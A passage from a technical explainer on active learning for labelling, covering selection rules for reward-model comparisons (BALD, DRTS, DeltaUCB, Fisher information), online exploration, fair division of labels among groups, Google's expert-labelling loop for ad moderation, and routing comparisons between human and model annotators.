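Most of the experiments used CartPole, in which the policy moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Clarke found that retraining the reward model from scratch after each round reduced the number of comparisons needed, but this helped random choice as well as BALD. Requesting one comparison at a time instead of ten also helped BALD, because the ten highest-ranked pairs gave overlapping information. Even with both changes, none of the four selection rules beat random choice.

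The ensemble could at least recognise redundant pairs. In one version of the task, Clarke added 50 copies of a single pair to a pool of 50 candidates. With random choice, about half of the comparisons were of the copies and learning was slower, while BALD did about as well as before.

Clarke's best explanation was that CartPole is too easy. About 30 comparisons were enough to solve it, and earlier work on images suggested that uncertainty estimates are poor until a model has seen about 50 labels. By the time the ensemble could guide the choice of pairs, the reward model was already good enough.

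On a harder task, BALD did need fewer comparisons than random choice, although Clarke ran each method only three times. The policy moved around a 16-cell grid with one goal cell and one lava cell. When it moved at random, about 95% of clips earned nothing, 4% ended in lava and 1% reached the goal, so a random pair had about a 2% chance of including a clip that reached the goal. A person comparing 100 random pairs would see about two such pairs, but a rule that picks 100 pairs from 1,000 candidates has about 20 to choose from.

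This is the situation in Dasgupta's circle example, where almost every randomly chosen case gets the same uninformative answer. Selection can find the rare informative pairs only if the policy sometimes produces them. If only one clip in 100,000 reached the goal, the 1,000 candidates would probably include none that did, and neither method would learn much.

### Ensembles that start from one pretrained model

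Researchers can train each reward model from scratch for robots and grid worlds, but a reward model for text starts from a pretrained language model. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested whether disagreement still works as a selection rule with pretrained models. Gleave and Irving read the 2017 results as an improvement in around three-quarters of tasks, so they had some reason to expect a gain.

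Their data were comparisons that people had already made between machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. The learner could reveal 4,096 of about 93,000 hidden labels. Each time, it drew 16 pairs at random and revealed the label of the pair that its selection rule ranked highest. Gleave and Irving tried three rules: 

- The uncertainty rule chose the pair with a prediction closest to 50–50.
- The variance rule chose the pair on which the ensemble's predictions varied most.
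- The Thompson rule picked one model from the ensemble at random and followed that model's highest predicted reward.

None of them was significantly more accurate than random choice over five runs. The same was true when the learner could reveal only 1,024 labels.

A 50–50 prediction is an especially poor guide to which pairs to label in this task, since people often disagree about which of two summaries is better. The variance rule was supposed to avoid that problem. To find out why it failed, Gleave and Irving needed to know exactly how wrong each prediction was, which they couldn't measure from single human labels. They trained one model on all the comparisons and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained an ensemble on labels drawn from those probabilities and checked whether its members disagreed most where their average was most wrong.

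Disagreement among the models was only weakly related to error. The rank correlation was 0.25 for an ensemble of three models and 0.36 for one of 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. The averaged predictions were well calibrated, even though disagreement was a poor guide to which of them were wrong. When the ensemble gave a summary a 70% chance of winning, that summary won about 70% of the time.

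A rough calculation shows how much the weak correlation between disagreement and error limits selection. If errors are normally distributed and a learner could see them, choosing the worst of 16 pairs would give an error about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean on average. Choosing the most disputed pair instead gives an error only about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean if the correlation is 0.36, and about 0.4 if it is 0.25. Variation between runs could easily hide any remaining gain.

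Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble's members were too similar. Each was a copy of the same pretrained model with a new, randomly initialised final layer, and was trained on a random half of the comparisons. Fine-tuning changes a pretrained model relatively little, so the copies share much of the same knowledge and many of the same gaps. If the original model hardly represents whether a summary invents a fact, all the copies may confidently give the higher score to a fluent but false summary. Because the copies agree, people are never asked to compare that pair.

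If this explanation is right, staying close to a pretrained model lets a reward model learn from few labels, but also makes its copies disagree too little to show which labels it needs. Gleave and Irving suggested building ensembles from several separately pretrained models, but did not test this. They also noted that summarization may be unusually hard for active learning if most pairs are about equally informative.

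*RewardUQ* (2026), by researchers at ETH Zurich, compared common ways to estimate uncertainty in reward models. It found that the model's size and initialisation mattered most for performance, and that most earlier work could have benefited from different design choices. This is some indirect evidence that a developer may gain more from choosing a better starting model than from refining the rule for selecting pairs.

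### Choosing among the answers of thirty models

Gleave and Irving's learner could only choose among pairs that already existed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) first generates many answers to each prompt and then chooses which two to compare. The answers come from 30 language models in 12 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. A reward model predicts a score for each answer and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction, a selection rule picks two answers, and a judge decides which is better. The reward model then trains on the new comparisons before the next batch.

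The reward model is an *epistemic neural network*, a network that represents its uncertainty from lack of data. A pretrained language model, which stays frozen, turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers. Several small networks, called heads, each convert this list into a score. The average of their scores is the prediction r, and the standard deviation σ is the uncertainty, which gives a range for each answer:

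lower bound = r − βσ, upper bound = r + βσ

where β is a constant that the developer sets.

Two additions to the training keep the range meaningful. Because comparisons determine only differences between scores, the heads' scores could drift apart by a constant and make the heads appear to disagree, so the training pulls the scores towards zero. It also pulls each head towards its own random starting point, with a strength that decreases during training, to keep the heads from all converging on the same solution. This second pull partly addresses the problem that Gleave and Irving described, but all the heads still use the same frozen representation, so none of them can draw a distinction that the representation lacks.

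The rules for choosing a pair are easiest to follow with numbers. These are invented predictions for four answers to one question:

| Answer | Predicted score | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.7 | 1.7 |
| D | −1.0 | −1.4 | −0.6 |

InfoMax, an existing rule, selects the pair whose comparison has the least certain result. Given these ranges, the probability that B beats C could be anything from 23% to 96%. This is the widest interval of any pair, so InfoMax selects B and C.

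Double Thompson sampling, also an existing rule, is designed to find good answers. It draws a random score for each answer from that answer's range and picks the answer with the highest score. It then redraws the scores until a different answer comes first, and pairs the two. C and D can't score above the bottom of A's range, so this rule compares A with B.

Melikidze and colleagues proposed two new rules for choosing pairs with a large difference in quality. *Double Reverse Thompson Sampling* (DRTS) also draws random scores twice, but pairs the highest-scoring answer from one draw with the lowest-scoring answer from the other. If it draws evenly from each answer's range, the lowest is almost always D, and the highest is A about three times in four and B otherwise.

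*DeltaUCB* uses no random draws. It chooses the pair with the largest possible gap between the upper bound of one answer and the lower bound of the other. For B and D the gap is 2.5 − (−1.4), or 3.9 points, which gives B a 98% chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry formula. The rule chooses B over A, despite A's higher prediction, because B might be the best answer. Both new rules therefore still explore, but they focus on uncertain answers that might be very good or very bad.

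### Why a large quality gap can help

A pair of answers may be worth comparing even when the result is almost certain and the label would do little to improve the reward model. In ActiveUltraFeedback, the reward model only selects the pairs. Melikidze and colleagues use the finished set of comparisons to train other models, and a comparison that greatly improves the reward model may be a poor training example for those models.

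Most of their experiments trained the final policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to the starting model. If A and B are nearly equal, an annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry formula prefers A in 62 of 100 comparisons. Those 62 push the policy towards A and the other 38 push it towards B, a net 24 in the right direction. For A and D, 95 comparisons push the policy towards A and 5 push it away, a net 90.

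Even a correct label may be of little use when both answers are good, because training on it lowers the probability of the rejected answer, which is also good. Melikidze and colleagues build on the *delta learning hypothesis*, proposed by other researchers in 2025, that the difference in quality between two answers matters more for training than how good either one is. Their new rules selected pairs with a good preferred answer and a much weaker rejected one, while double Thompson sampling often compared two strong answers.

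The table shows how many points out of 100 each method gained over the starting model, the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3. The policy tests cover school mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general chat. For the last column, the researchers trained a separate reward model on the same comparisons and tested how well it recognises good answers.

| How the pair is chosen | Answers to judge per prompt | Policy, average gain | Reward model, gain |
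|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best of four random answers against one of the others | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Best against worst of all thirty | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Large Qwen model against small Qwen model | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points for the policy and 2 points for the reward model as noise. By this standard, choosing the most uncertain pairs produced a worse policy than choosing pairs at random, and a reward model that was no better. The two new rules beat random choice on both.

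The general chat test strongly affects the policy averages because the new rules gained 26 to 28 points on it. Without that test, the average gain is 8.3 points for DRTS, 6.7 for DeltaUCB and 3.6 for random pairs, so the advantage is smaller but still clear. The ranking also depends on the training method. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, random pairs and double Thompson sampling did much better than with DPO, but only with large datasets. The new rules were still among the best and needed far fewer comparisons to reach their highest scores.

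### What one-sixth of the annotations means

Melikidze and colleagues claim comparable or better results with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. The figure comes from policies trained on parts of each dataset. A policy trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by the new rules outperformed one trained on 60,000 chosen at random or by the older rules. The reduction in data was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected comparisons to match those trained on the full dataset without active selection.

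A large language model, not people, supplied these labels. It scored each answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the answer with the higher average counted as preferred. Melikidze and colleagues say that they used a model to make large, controlled comparisons affordable, and that they don't mean to replace human judgement entirely. The experiments also didn't reduce the amount of judging, because the model scored all the answers beforehand so that every rule could use the same scores. With about 60,000 prompts, this meant generating and scoring roughly 1.8 million answers.

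The result might be stronger or weaker with real experts. Experts disagree most about pairs of similar quality, which favours selection rules that avoid those pairs. But developers mainly pay experts to notice differences that a model would miss, and these are more common between two good answers than between a good answer and a poor one. A policy trained only on pairs that differ widely in quality might learn to avoid the mistakes of small models without learning what separates an adequate treatment plan from an excellent one.

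The row for the Qwen models makes this concern more serious. The method in that row assumes, without anyone judging the answers, that a 32-billion-parameter model gives a better answer than a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same family. The policy trained on these pairs scored one point higher than with DRTS. The method did much worse for training reward models, and its advantage for policies disappeared with IPO and SimPO. Still, if a developer can guess the winner from the sizes of the two models, an expert's verdict on that pair adds very little. Before paying experts to compare wide-gap pairs, a developer should check that the experts' labels beat this free signal.

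### Close pairs that differ in many ways

An alternative rule chooses pairs by how precisely they would determine the reward model's weights. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving the Classics*, apply this idea from the statistics of experimental design to the last layer of a reward model, where the score is a weighted sum of features. If z is the difference between the features of two answers and P is the probability that the first one wins, the *Fisher information* in one comparison is

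information = P × (1 − P) × z zᵀ

where z zᵀ is the table of products of every pair of entries in z.

The first part, P × (1 − P), is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.048 when one answer has a 95% chance of being preferred, so the even match gives more than five times as much information for the same difference in features. The second part is large when the answers differ in many ways. Two nearly identical answers are an even match, but z is close to zero, so comparing them gives almost no information. The rule therefore selects answers with similar scores but very different features, such as a short, blunt answer and a long, cautious one. The person's choice then shows how much weight to give each quality.

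The rule can also avoid redundant comparisons within a batch. The developer adds up the information from all the comparisons in each candidate batch and chooses the batch whose total has the largest determinant, a number that summarises how well the comparisons determine all the weights together. Suppose there are two features and every comparison is an even match. Two comparisons that vary only the first feature give a determinant of zero, because they give no information about the second weight. One comparison for each feature gives 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.0625.

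DeltaUCB would usually reject the pairs that the Fisher rule ranks highest, because the Fisher rule aims to estimate a reward model's weights precisely, while DeltaUCB aims to create good examples for training a policy. The Fisher rule's formula assumes that the features are fixed and that the annotator's errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Melikidze and colleagues did not include the Fisher rule in their comparison, but DeltaUCB also produced the best reward model there, which suggests that the theory may not carry over well when all the layers of a new reward model are trained on the chosen pairs.

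### Selecting pairs while the policy trains

In ActiveUltraFeedback, the thirty models that write the answers never change, whereas Google DeepMind's researchers have studied selection from the outputs of the model they want to improve. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) found that double Thompson sampling with an epistemic neural network was the best of the methods it compared, but in ActiveUltraFeedback this rule did worse than random choice. The purposes also differed, because the 2024 experiments improved only the reward model and left the language model unchanged. A comparison between two strong answers could therefore help the reward model pick the best one.

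Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, update both models as the comparisons arrive. They started from Gemma, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters, and compared four ways of collecting feedback:

- The offline method collects all comparisons from the starting model, then trains the reward model, then the policy.
- The periodic method stops after every 400 batches and retrains both models, using answers from the latest policy for the next comparisons.
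- The online method adjusts both models after every batch of 64 comparisons.
- Information-directed exploration adds an ensemble of heads that estimate the reward model's uncertainty, and uses this estimate to choose which answers to compare.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the algorithm matched the offline method with 200,000. At $50 per expert judgement, that would reduce the cost from $10 million to $1 million. Because the policy changes after each batch, the comparisons would have to be collected in about 310 rounds of 64. If 64 experts each made one comparison per round, and each comparison took half an hour, this would take about 155 hours, or four working weeks, plus training time. This is feasible, but the developer would have to keep all 64 experts available and wait for the slowest one in every round.

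Selection accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. Some of it comes from using current answers, as in the 2017 experiments, and some from a change to the training signal that Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. If the reward model gives an answer a probability p of beating another, the policy normally trains on that answer with a strength of p − ½. At p = 0.7, this is +0.2 for the better answer and −0.2 for the worse one. The nudge adds a small constant to both, so with an invented value of 0.05 they become +0.25 and −0.15. Without the nudge, online training improved at first and then collapsed, probably because lowering the probability of one answer raises the probability of others, including bad ones that nobody has judged.

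Their online method also suggests a way to use both uncertain pairs and pairs with large gaps. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers and the annotator compares two of them. The policy then trains on that pair and on the answers with the highest and lowest reward-model scores, a pair that needs no human label. A developer could spend expert time on pairs that improve the reward model, and use the reward model to supply clear contrasts for training the policy. This avoids paying experts for obvious verdicts, but the policy then depends heavily on the reward model's scores for answers that no person has seen.

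Again, people made none of the comparisons. A larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, simulated the annotator. It turned its scores into probabilities with the Bradley–Terry formula and drew each choice at random from them. The annotator's noise therefore had exactly the form the learner assumed, whereas experts' errors often follow a pattern. The same simulator also measured the final win rates, so a policy that had learned to exploit the simulator's weaknesses would have scored higher even if people liked its answers less.

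Asghari and colleagues also predict that one million labels with their method would match a billion labels offline, a thousandfold saving. This prediction extrapolates far beyond the 200,000 comparisons in their experiments. The active exploration studies they review report two- to fivefold savings, on a narrower range of prompts.

### Dividing comparisons among groups

All these rules score a comparison by how much it improves a single model on average. When people want different things from a system, the rules may favour those whose preferences are easiest to learn. Suppose nurses and parents both use a health assistant, and a comparison reduces prediction error by 0.30 units if a nurse makes it and 0.25 if a parent does. A rule that minimises average error would select only nurses until their comparisons became less useful than parents', even though the initial difference is small.

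Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose a way to divide a fixed budget more deliberately. A language model first predicts how each person would compare each pair of answers, based on a profile of that person. The developer can then replace some of these predictions with real labels. Each person has a score U, which is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that represent them, counting real labels as having no error. The value of asking person i about one more pair is roughly

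value ≈ expected error removed × wᵢ × (Uᵢ + ε)^(ρ − 1)

The weight wᵢ is higher for people in a group that the developer wants to favour, and ε is a small constant. Lowering ρ shifts the budget towards people with low scores, whom the current labels represent badly. At ρ = 1 the last factor is always 1, so the rule maximises the average if no group is favoured.

In one of their main settings, members of the favoured group have twice the normal weight, ε is 0.5 and ρ is −5. If one person has a score of 0.9 and another has 0.7, the last factor is (1.4/1.2)⁶, or about 2.5, times as large for the second person. If a comparison would remove the same expected error for both, the rule selects the second person, even if the first belongs to the favoured group. As people receive real labels, their scores rise and their priority falls.

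Ding and colleagues prove that choosing the most valuable comparison at each step maximises the estimated total under this objective, so the software doesn't have to search through combinations. They also prove that maximising the plain average can leave one group with an arbitrarily low score, even when the budget is enough to meet every group's minimum requirement.

In the experiments, real labels replaced 20% of the predictions. Policies trained on this mixture recovered 75% to 86% of the performance gap between training on only predicted labels and training on only real ones. They also predicted people's preferences better than policies trained with the same number of randomly selected labels, including for people who were not in the training data. However, the "real" labels in these training experiments were synthetic preferences of invented people, and the favoured group was a random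 10% of them. Real groups are harder to serve because their members often share preferences that a language model gets wrong in the same way.

Errors of that kind could distort the rule's choices, because it uses other language models to estimate the error in a prediction before anyone provides the label. If the main model gives an answer a 90% chance of winning and the others average 30%, the expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9², or 0.57, and the comparison gets high priority. But if the true chance is 30% and every model gives 90%, the estimate is only 0.09, so the group appears well represented and the rule prioritizes comparisons from other groups. A developer can guard against this by reserving part of the budget for random comparisons from every group and using them to check the estimated scores.

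## Sending borderline advertisements to policy experts

Random choice is hard to beat when most cases are informative, but it is a poor way to find rare ones, such as ads that break Google's rules. Fewer than 1% of the ads in Google's traffic are clickbait, for example, so an expert who reads 1,000 random ads can expect to see fewer than ten. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google's advertising team picks ads for experts to label. Models trained on a few hundred of these labels agreed with the experts at least as well as models trained on about 100,000 crowd workers' labels.

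### Why good labels are scarce and go out of date

Besides rarity, the need for expert judgement makes labeling expensive. Whether an ad misleads or offends people often depends on culture and context, and crowd workers miss much of this. On borderline ads, their agreement with experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.59 on the easier of two tasks and 0.41 on the harder one.

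Labels also go out of date when policies change. Google made 35 policy updates in 2025 and blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads that year, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*. Google's *Updates to AI labeling requirements (July 2026)* gives a more recent example, regulations in the European Union, India and New York that require disclosures on certain ads with AI-generated or edited material. An expert may have correctly labeled such an ad acceptable without a disclosure before the rules applied, and that label is now wrong even though the ad has not changed.

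Google has also tried to avoid labels altogether. In *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compare images with written descriptions of what a policy forbids. People and a language model refine these descriptions together. After a policy change, the team can edit the descriptions instead of collecting a new training set. This should work best for rules that are easy to put into words. Experts are still useful for ads that a written rule doesn't clearly cover.

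### How the loop finds borderline ads

Krause and Chang's process starts with a language model that has seen no expert labels:

1. The model receives a definition of clickbait, perhaps with a few examples, and labels a large pool of ads as clickbait or benign.
2. Software groups similar ads into clusters, separately for the ads with each label.
3. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model has probably confused the two classes. The software looks there for the pairs of ads that are closest together but have opposite labels.
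4. Experts label both ads in each pair. If they don't have time for every pair, the software gives priority to pairs that cover a larger area of the pool.
5. The software splits the expert labels at random into a test set and a training set. It fine-tunes the model on the training set and repeats the process with the new model.

Suppose the model labels "This one fruit melts belly fat" as clickbait and "The fruit that slims you overnight" as benign. If the expert calls both clickbait, her labels show that the model's boundary is in the wrong place. If she agrees with the model on both, they show that the boundary runs between two very similar ads.

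Unlike choosing the ads with predictions closest to 50–50, this rule would send both headlines to an expert even if the model were confident about each, because their labels are hard to reconcile. Searching many overlapping clusters also keeps each batch diverse.

After each round, the team uses the test set to measure how well experts agree with one another and how well the model agrees with them. The loop stops when the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another, or when it stops improving. Krause and Chang use kappa for both measurements because they don't assume that every ad has a single correct label. In their experiments, all the models stopped improving before they reached the experts' level of agreement.

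### Results for two small models

Krause and Chang fine-tuned two versions of Google's Gemini Nano, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. The easier task took six rounds and produced about 400 expert-labelled ads for training and 250 for testing. The harder task took five rounds, with about 250 for training and 150 for testing. The table gives each model's kappa with the experts:

| Task | Model | Trained on crowd labels | Trained on expert labels | Agreement between experts |
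|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1.8 billion | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Easier | 3.25 billion | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Harder | 1.8 billion | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Harder | 3.25 billion | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The larger model's kappa rose by 56% on the easier task and 65% on the harder one, but it closed only 44% and 27% of the gap to the experts, respectively. The smaller model gained almost nothing, so its capacity was probably the main limit, but it reached the same poor result with far fewer labels.

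Cutting 100,000 training labels to 400 is a 250-fold reduction, and cutting them to 250 is a 400-fold reduction. The 10,000-fold figure in the title refers to larger models in Google's production systems, for which Krause and Chang give no label counts or kappas. These systems must have started with much larger datasets, since a 10,000-fold cut to the experiment's 100,000 labels would leave only ten.

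Costs also fall much less than the number of labels does. If a crowd label costs 10 cents, 100,000 cost $10,000. On the easier task, pairs of experts labelled about 650 ads for training and testing. If each judgement takes five minutes at $100 an hour, those labels cost about $10,800. At these assumed prices, the developer saves no money but gets a better model from the larger version of Nano. The expert labels also take only about 108 hours, so a small team could replace them within a week or two of a policy change.

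### Better selection or better labels

The two training sets differed in who labelled the ads, how the team chose them, and what share of them were violations. About 40% of the expert-labelled ads were violations, compared with about 5% of the crowd-labelled ones. No arm of the experiment used expert labels on randomly chosen ads, so the results can't show how much of the gain came from selection and how much from better labels.

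Some form of selection was necessary. If 1% of ads are violations, 400 random ads contain about four, which is too few to train on, while the selected set contained about 160. But a simpler rule, such as sampling from the ads that the model flags, might have found as many. To isolate the effect of label quality, the team could also have trained a model on crowd labels for the selected ads. It already had those labels from measuring how well the crowd agreed with the experts.

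OpenAI compared active learning with random sampling three years earlier, when it built a filter for harmful text. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, trained the filter twice, starting both times from the same 6,000 public examples. In each of three rounds, they added about 2,000 samples from a pool of 500,000, chosen at random in one run and by active learning in the other. About 40% of the actively chosen samples were harmful, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. For hateful content with threats, the shares were 0.67% and 0.03%, or about 40 examples and two examples over the three rounds. On test samples from OpenAI's ordinary traffic, the filter trained on actively chosen samples improved more in every category.

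This is good evidence that selection helps when violations are rare, but weaker evidence for choosing borderline cases in particular, because OpenAI combined random samples, samples that the filter scored as likely violations, and samples with a score near 50%. *Is More Data Better?* (2022) reports a similar advantage on abusive language. A model trained by active learning on 1.5% of 20,000 labelled examples beat one trained on all of them, and the advantage of active learning over random sampling grew as abuse became rarer.

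More recent results are mixed. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, compared random sampling with eight selection rules on two sets of texts in which about 1% belonged to the target class. On news articles, choosing the texts with predictions closest to 50–50 raised the classifier's F1 from 0.52 to 0.69. On social media comments, where the target was hate speech about religious groups, the same rule lowered F1 from 0.13 to 0.05. The classifier was so inaccurate on the comments that its uncertainty was little use for choosing which ones to label.

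Google's test sets came from the same selection as the expert-labelled training sets. Models trained on crowd labels had learned from mostly benign ads, so they may have called too few of the borderline ads violations. The random split could also have put one ad from a pair in the training set and the other, very similar ad in the test set, which would have favoured the models trained on expert labels. The test sets were also small. With 150 ads, a kappa of 0.38 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.15, as large as the whole gain on the harder task.

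These kappas also don't carry over to ordinary traffic. Suppose a model catches 75% of violations and wrongly flags 20% of benign ads on a test set that is 40% violations. Its kappa is about 0.55. In ordinary traffic, where 1% of ads are violations, most benign ads are easy, so suppose the model still catches 75% of violations but wrongly flags only 2% of benign ads. Its accuracy is about 98%, but its kappa falls to 0.39, and only about a quarter of the ads it flags are violations. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) reports that kappa collapsed for the same reason on criteria where expert reviewers nearly always gave the same verdict.

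### Why the experts have to agree

Krause and Chang report that, in their use cases, expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts' kappa was above 0.8. They don't show the data behind this threshold, but there are good reasons to expect a small training set to need consistent labels.

If two experts each call 40% of ads violations and have a kappa of 0.8, they agree on about 90% of the ads. If their mistakes are independent and equally frequent, each expert is wrong on about 5%, or 13 ads in 250. If the crowd also called 40% of the ads violations, its kappa of 0.41 on the harder task would mean it disagreed with the experts on about 28%, or 71 ads in 250.

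A large training set can tolerate random mistakes like these because similar ads with correct labels outweigh them. In a set of 250 borderline ads, each label may be the only information about its part of the boundary, so an incorrect one moves the boundary in the wrong direction.

Judging by the table, 0.8 seems to be only a rule of thumb. The larger model improved on the harder task even though agreement between experts was just below 0.8, at 0.78, while the smaller model gained almost nothing on the easier task, where agreement was 0.81. The threshold is also hard to meet with this method, which deliberately sends experts the ads on which they are most likely to disagree.

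Teams can raise agreement by revising the written rules. In regular calibration sessions, OpenAI reviewed ambiguous cases and added examples and clearer definitions to its instructions. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a senior expert settles each disputed label, and persistent disagreements lead to changes in the labelling protocol. When experts disagree for good reasons rather than because the task is ambiguous, a larger group decides.

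Experts can also explain their decisions. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), experts label cases on which several language models disagree and give a reason for each label. They don't see the models' answers, because those might influence them. A language model then uses the labels and reasons to revise the written definitions, so an expert's work on one case can improve the labels on many others. A team that does this for ads should check that higher agreement means better labels. A rule that bans every headline with the word "miracle" is easy to apply consistently, but it would also ban ads for a film with that word in its title.

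### Violations the first model does not recognise

Google's loop can miss a whole type of violation. Suppose the first model labels every version of a new investment scam benign. If no similar ad is labeled a violation, the scam's cluster overlaps with no violation cluster, and the experts never see it. The test set won't include the scam either, because it comes from the same pairs. The model could then agree with the experts as often as they agree with each other, and the loop would stop while the scam was still getting through.

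If the first labelled examples of a rare class all come from one cluster, a selection rule can use up its whole budget before it finds another. *AnchorAL* (2024) calls this the *missed cluster effect*.

Silcock and Löwe measured how much of the target class goes missing. For the hate speech task, they started the learner with 50 hateful comments about Muslims and 50 random comments from outside the target class. It then chose 1,000 more comments to label over ten rounds, and they checked how much of the hate speech about other religions the final classifier recognised. For the news task, the learner started with world news and had to find sports articles as well. The table shows the share of the missing groups that the classifier recognised, averaged over 25 runs:

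| How the learner chooses texts | Sports articles | Hate speech about other religions |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56% | 17% |
| Prediction closest to 50–50 | 90% | 2% |
| Similar to a labelled text, but with a different prediction | 86% | 14% |
| Least like the labelled texts | 91% | 55% |

The third rule, contrastive active learning, is the closest to Google's, though it compares new texts with labelled ones rather than with each other. It did slightly worse than random sampling on hate speech. The last rule, discriminative active learning, did best. It trains a second classifier to tell labelled texts from unlabelled ones, then selects the texts that most clearly look unlabelled. Of the 101 target comments it found, 94 were about the missing groups. But no rule solved the hate speech task, since fewer than a fifth of the comments each classifier flagged were hate speech about a religious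 group.

Google's first model starts from a written definition and broad pretraining, so it may recognise more types of violation than a classifier trained on only one. To find types it still misses, a developer can also send experts some random ads, as OpenAI did with its traffic. This is expensive when the missing type is rare. If a scam makes up 0.1% of ads, experts have to read about 3,000 random ads for a 95% chance of seeing one. That is at least seven times the size of either of Google's expert-labelled training sets. User reports and searches for ads unlike any in the training set cost less, but neither can show that no type is missing.

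### Ads that offend only beside a search query

The number of cases grows much faster when an ad's meaning depends on what the user searched for. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing User Safety*, give the example of an ad for a "Night Out Dress", which is harmless on its own but inappropriate when someone searches for a dress for an eight-year-old's graduation. A reviewer who approves the ad in advance can't foresee every query. A million ads and a million queries make a trillion possible pairs, and Google's system handles about 100 billion pairs a day.

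Offensive pairs are so rare that human raters lose concentration and become inconsistent as they work through harmless ones. Offensive pairs can also spread if people click on an ad because it is shocking, since the advertising system may count those clicks as a sign of relevance.

To find examples for people to label, Kumar and colleagues started with ads that raters had already called offensive. They linked ads with similar images and landing pages into a network and spread the "offensive" label from the known ads to their neighbours. Ads that scored above a threshold supplied borderline query-ad pairs. This method can find an offensive ad with new wording if the picture is similar, but it is likely to miss an ad that resembles nothing in the original set. The 2025 loop instead looks for contradictions in a model's labels.

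People labelled several thousand of these pairs to train a large Gemini model. That model then labelled millions more to train a small one, which is fast enough to check an ad before it appears. In a live test, the new system showed over 80% fewer offensive pairs than the old one at the same rate of false alarms. Kumar and colleagues report this result only for the complete system, so we again don't know how much the selected examples contributed.

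Another Gemini model, not people, judged which pairs were offensive in the live test. Kumar and colleagues had checked this grader on difficult cases, and when it disagreed with an expert, a panel of policy experts sided with the grader more often than with the expert. Kumar and colleagues also gave the grader a different architecture from the model that labelled the training data, to reduce the risk that both would make the same mistakes. On a separate test with human labels, the new system's precision, averaged over all levels of recall, was more than twice the old system's.

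The network and the large model work best in English and other major languages. Kumar and colleagues expect to keep paying for new human labels because what people find offensive varies between cultures and changes over time.

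## Dividing labels between people and language models

Krause and Chang trained their small models on a few hundred expert labels, but a preference dataset for a language model often holds tens of thousands of comparisons. Many developers therefore use another language model to label most of the comparisons and pay people to label the rest. These developers then have to decide which comparisons to give to people.

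Model labels are cheap but often differ from people's. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), a model judge chose the same answer as a person in 68% of 155,577 comparisons. For some tasks the difference hardly matters. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared human and model labels for detecting hate speech on TikTok. With one classifier, $29 of model labels gave a macro F1 of 0.771, while $316 of human labels gave 0.726. Human labels did better with only one of the four classifiers tested. Active learning made human labelling cheaper, but not as cheap as model labels in bulk. Dividing the work between people and models makes sense when people label at least some of the cases better.

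### Predicting which division works best

Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, built a router, a program that decides whether a person or a model labels each comparison. They started from MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 comparisons that both people and GPT-4 had labelled. There are 2^10,000 ways to divide such a set, so the router has to predict how well a division will work:

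1. The researchers drew many different mixtures, each with some labels from people and the rest from GPT-4.
2. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score.
3. They trained a second model to predict the RewardBench result from the features of the comparisons that went to people, such as the subject, the complexity of the request and any safety concern.
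4. They searched for the division with the highest predicted result.

Suppose reward models do better when people label more of the medical comparisons, but no better when people label more of the simple arithmetic comparisons. The router then sends medical comparisons to people. It treats two comparisons with the same features alike, even if GPT-4 labels only one of them correctly.

Reward models trained on the chosen mixture of human and GPT-4 labels scored 7% to 13% higher on RewardBench than models trained on either kind alone. The router also worked on datasets it had not been trained on. On other tests, where the reward models picked the best of several answers, the mixture's advantage was 2% to 3%. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or with a moderate safety concern. GPT-4 probably handles the simplest requests as well as a person does, and people may also struggle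 with the hardest ones.

The mixture beat the all-human set, so some of the human labels must have been less useful than GPT-4's. Replacing careful experts' labels with a model's would probably help less.

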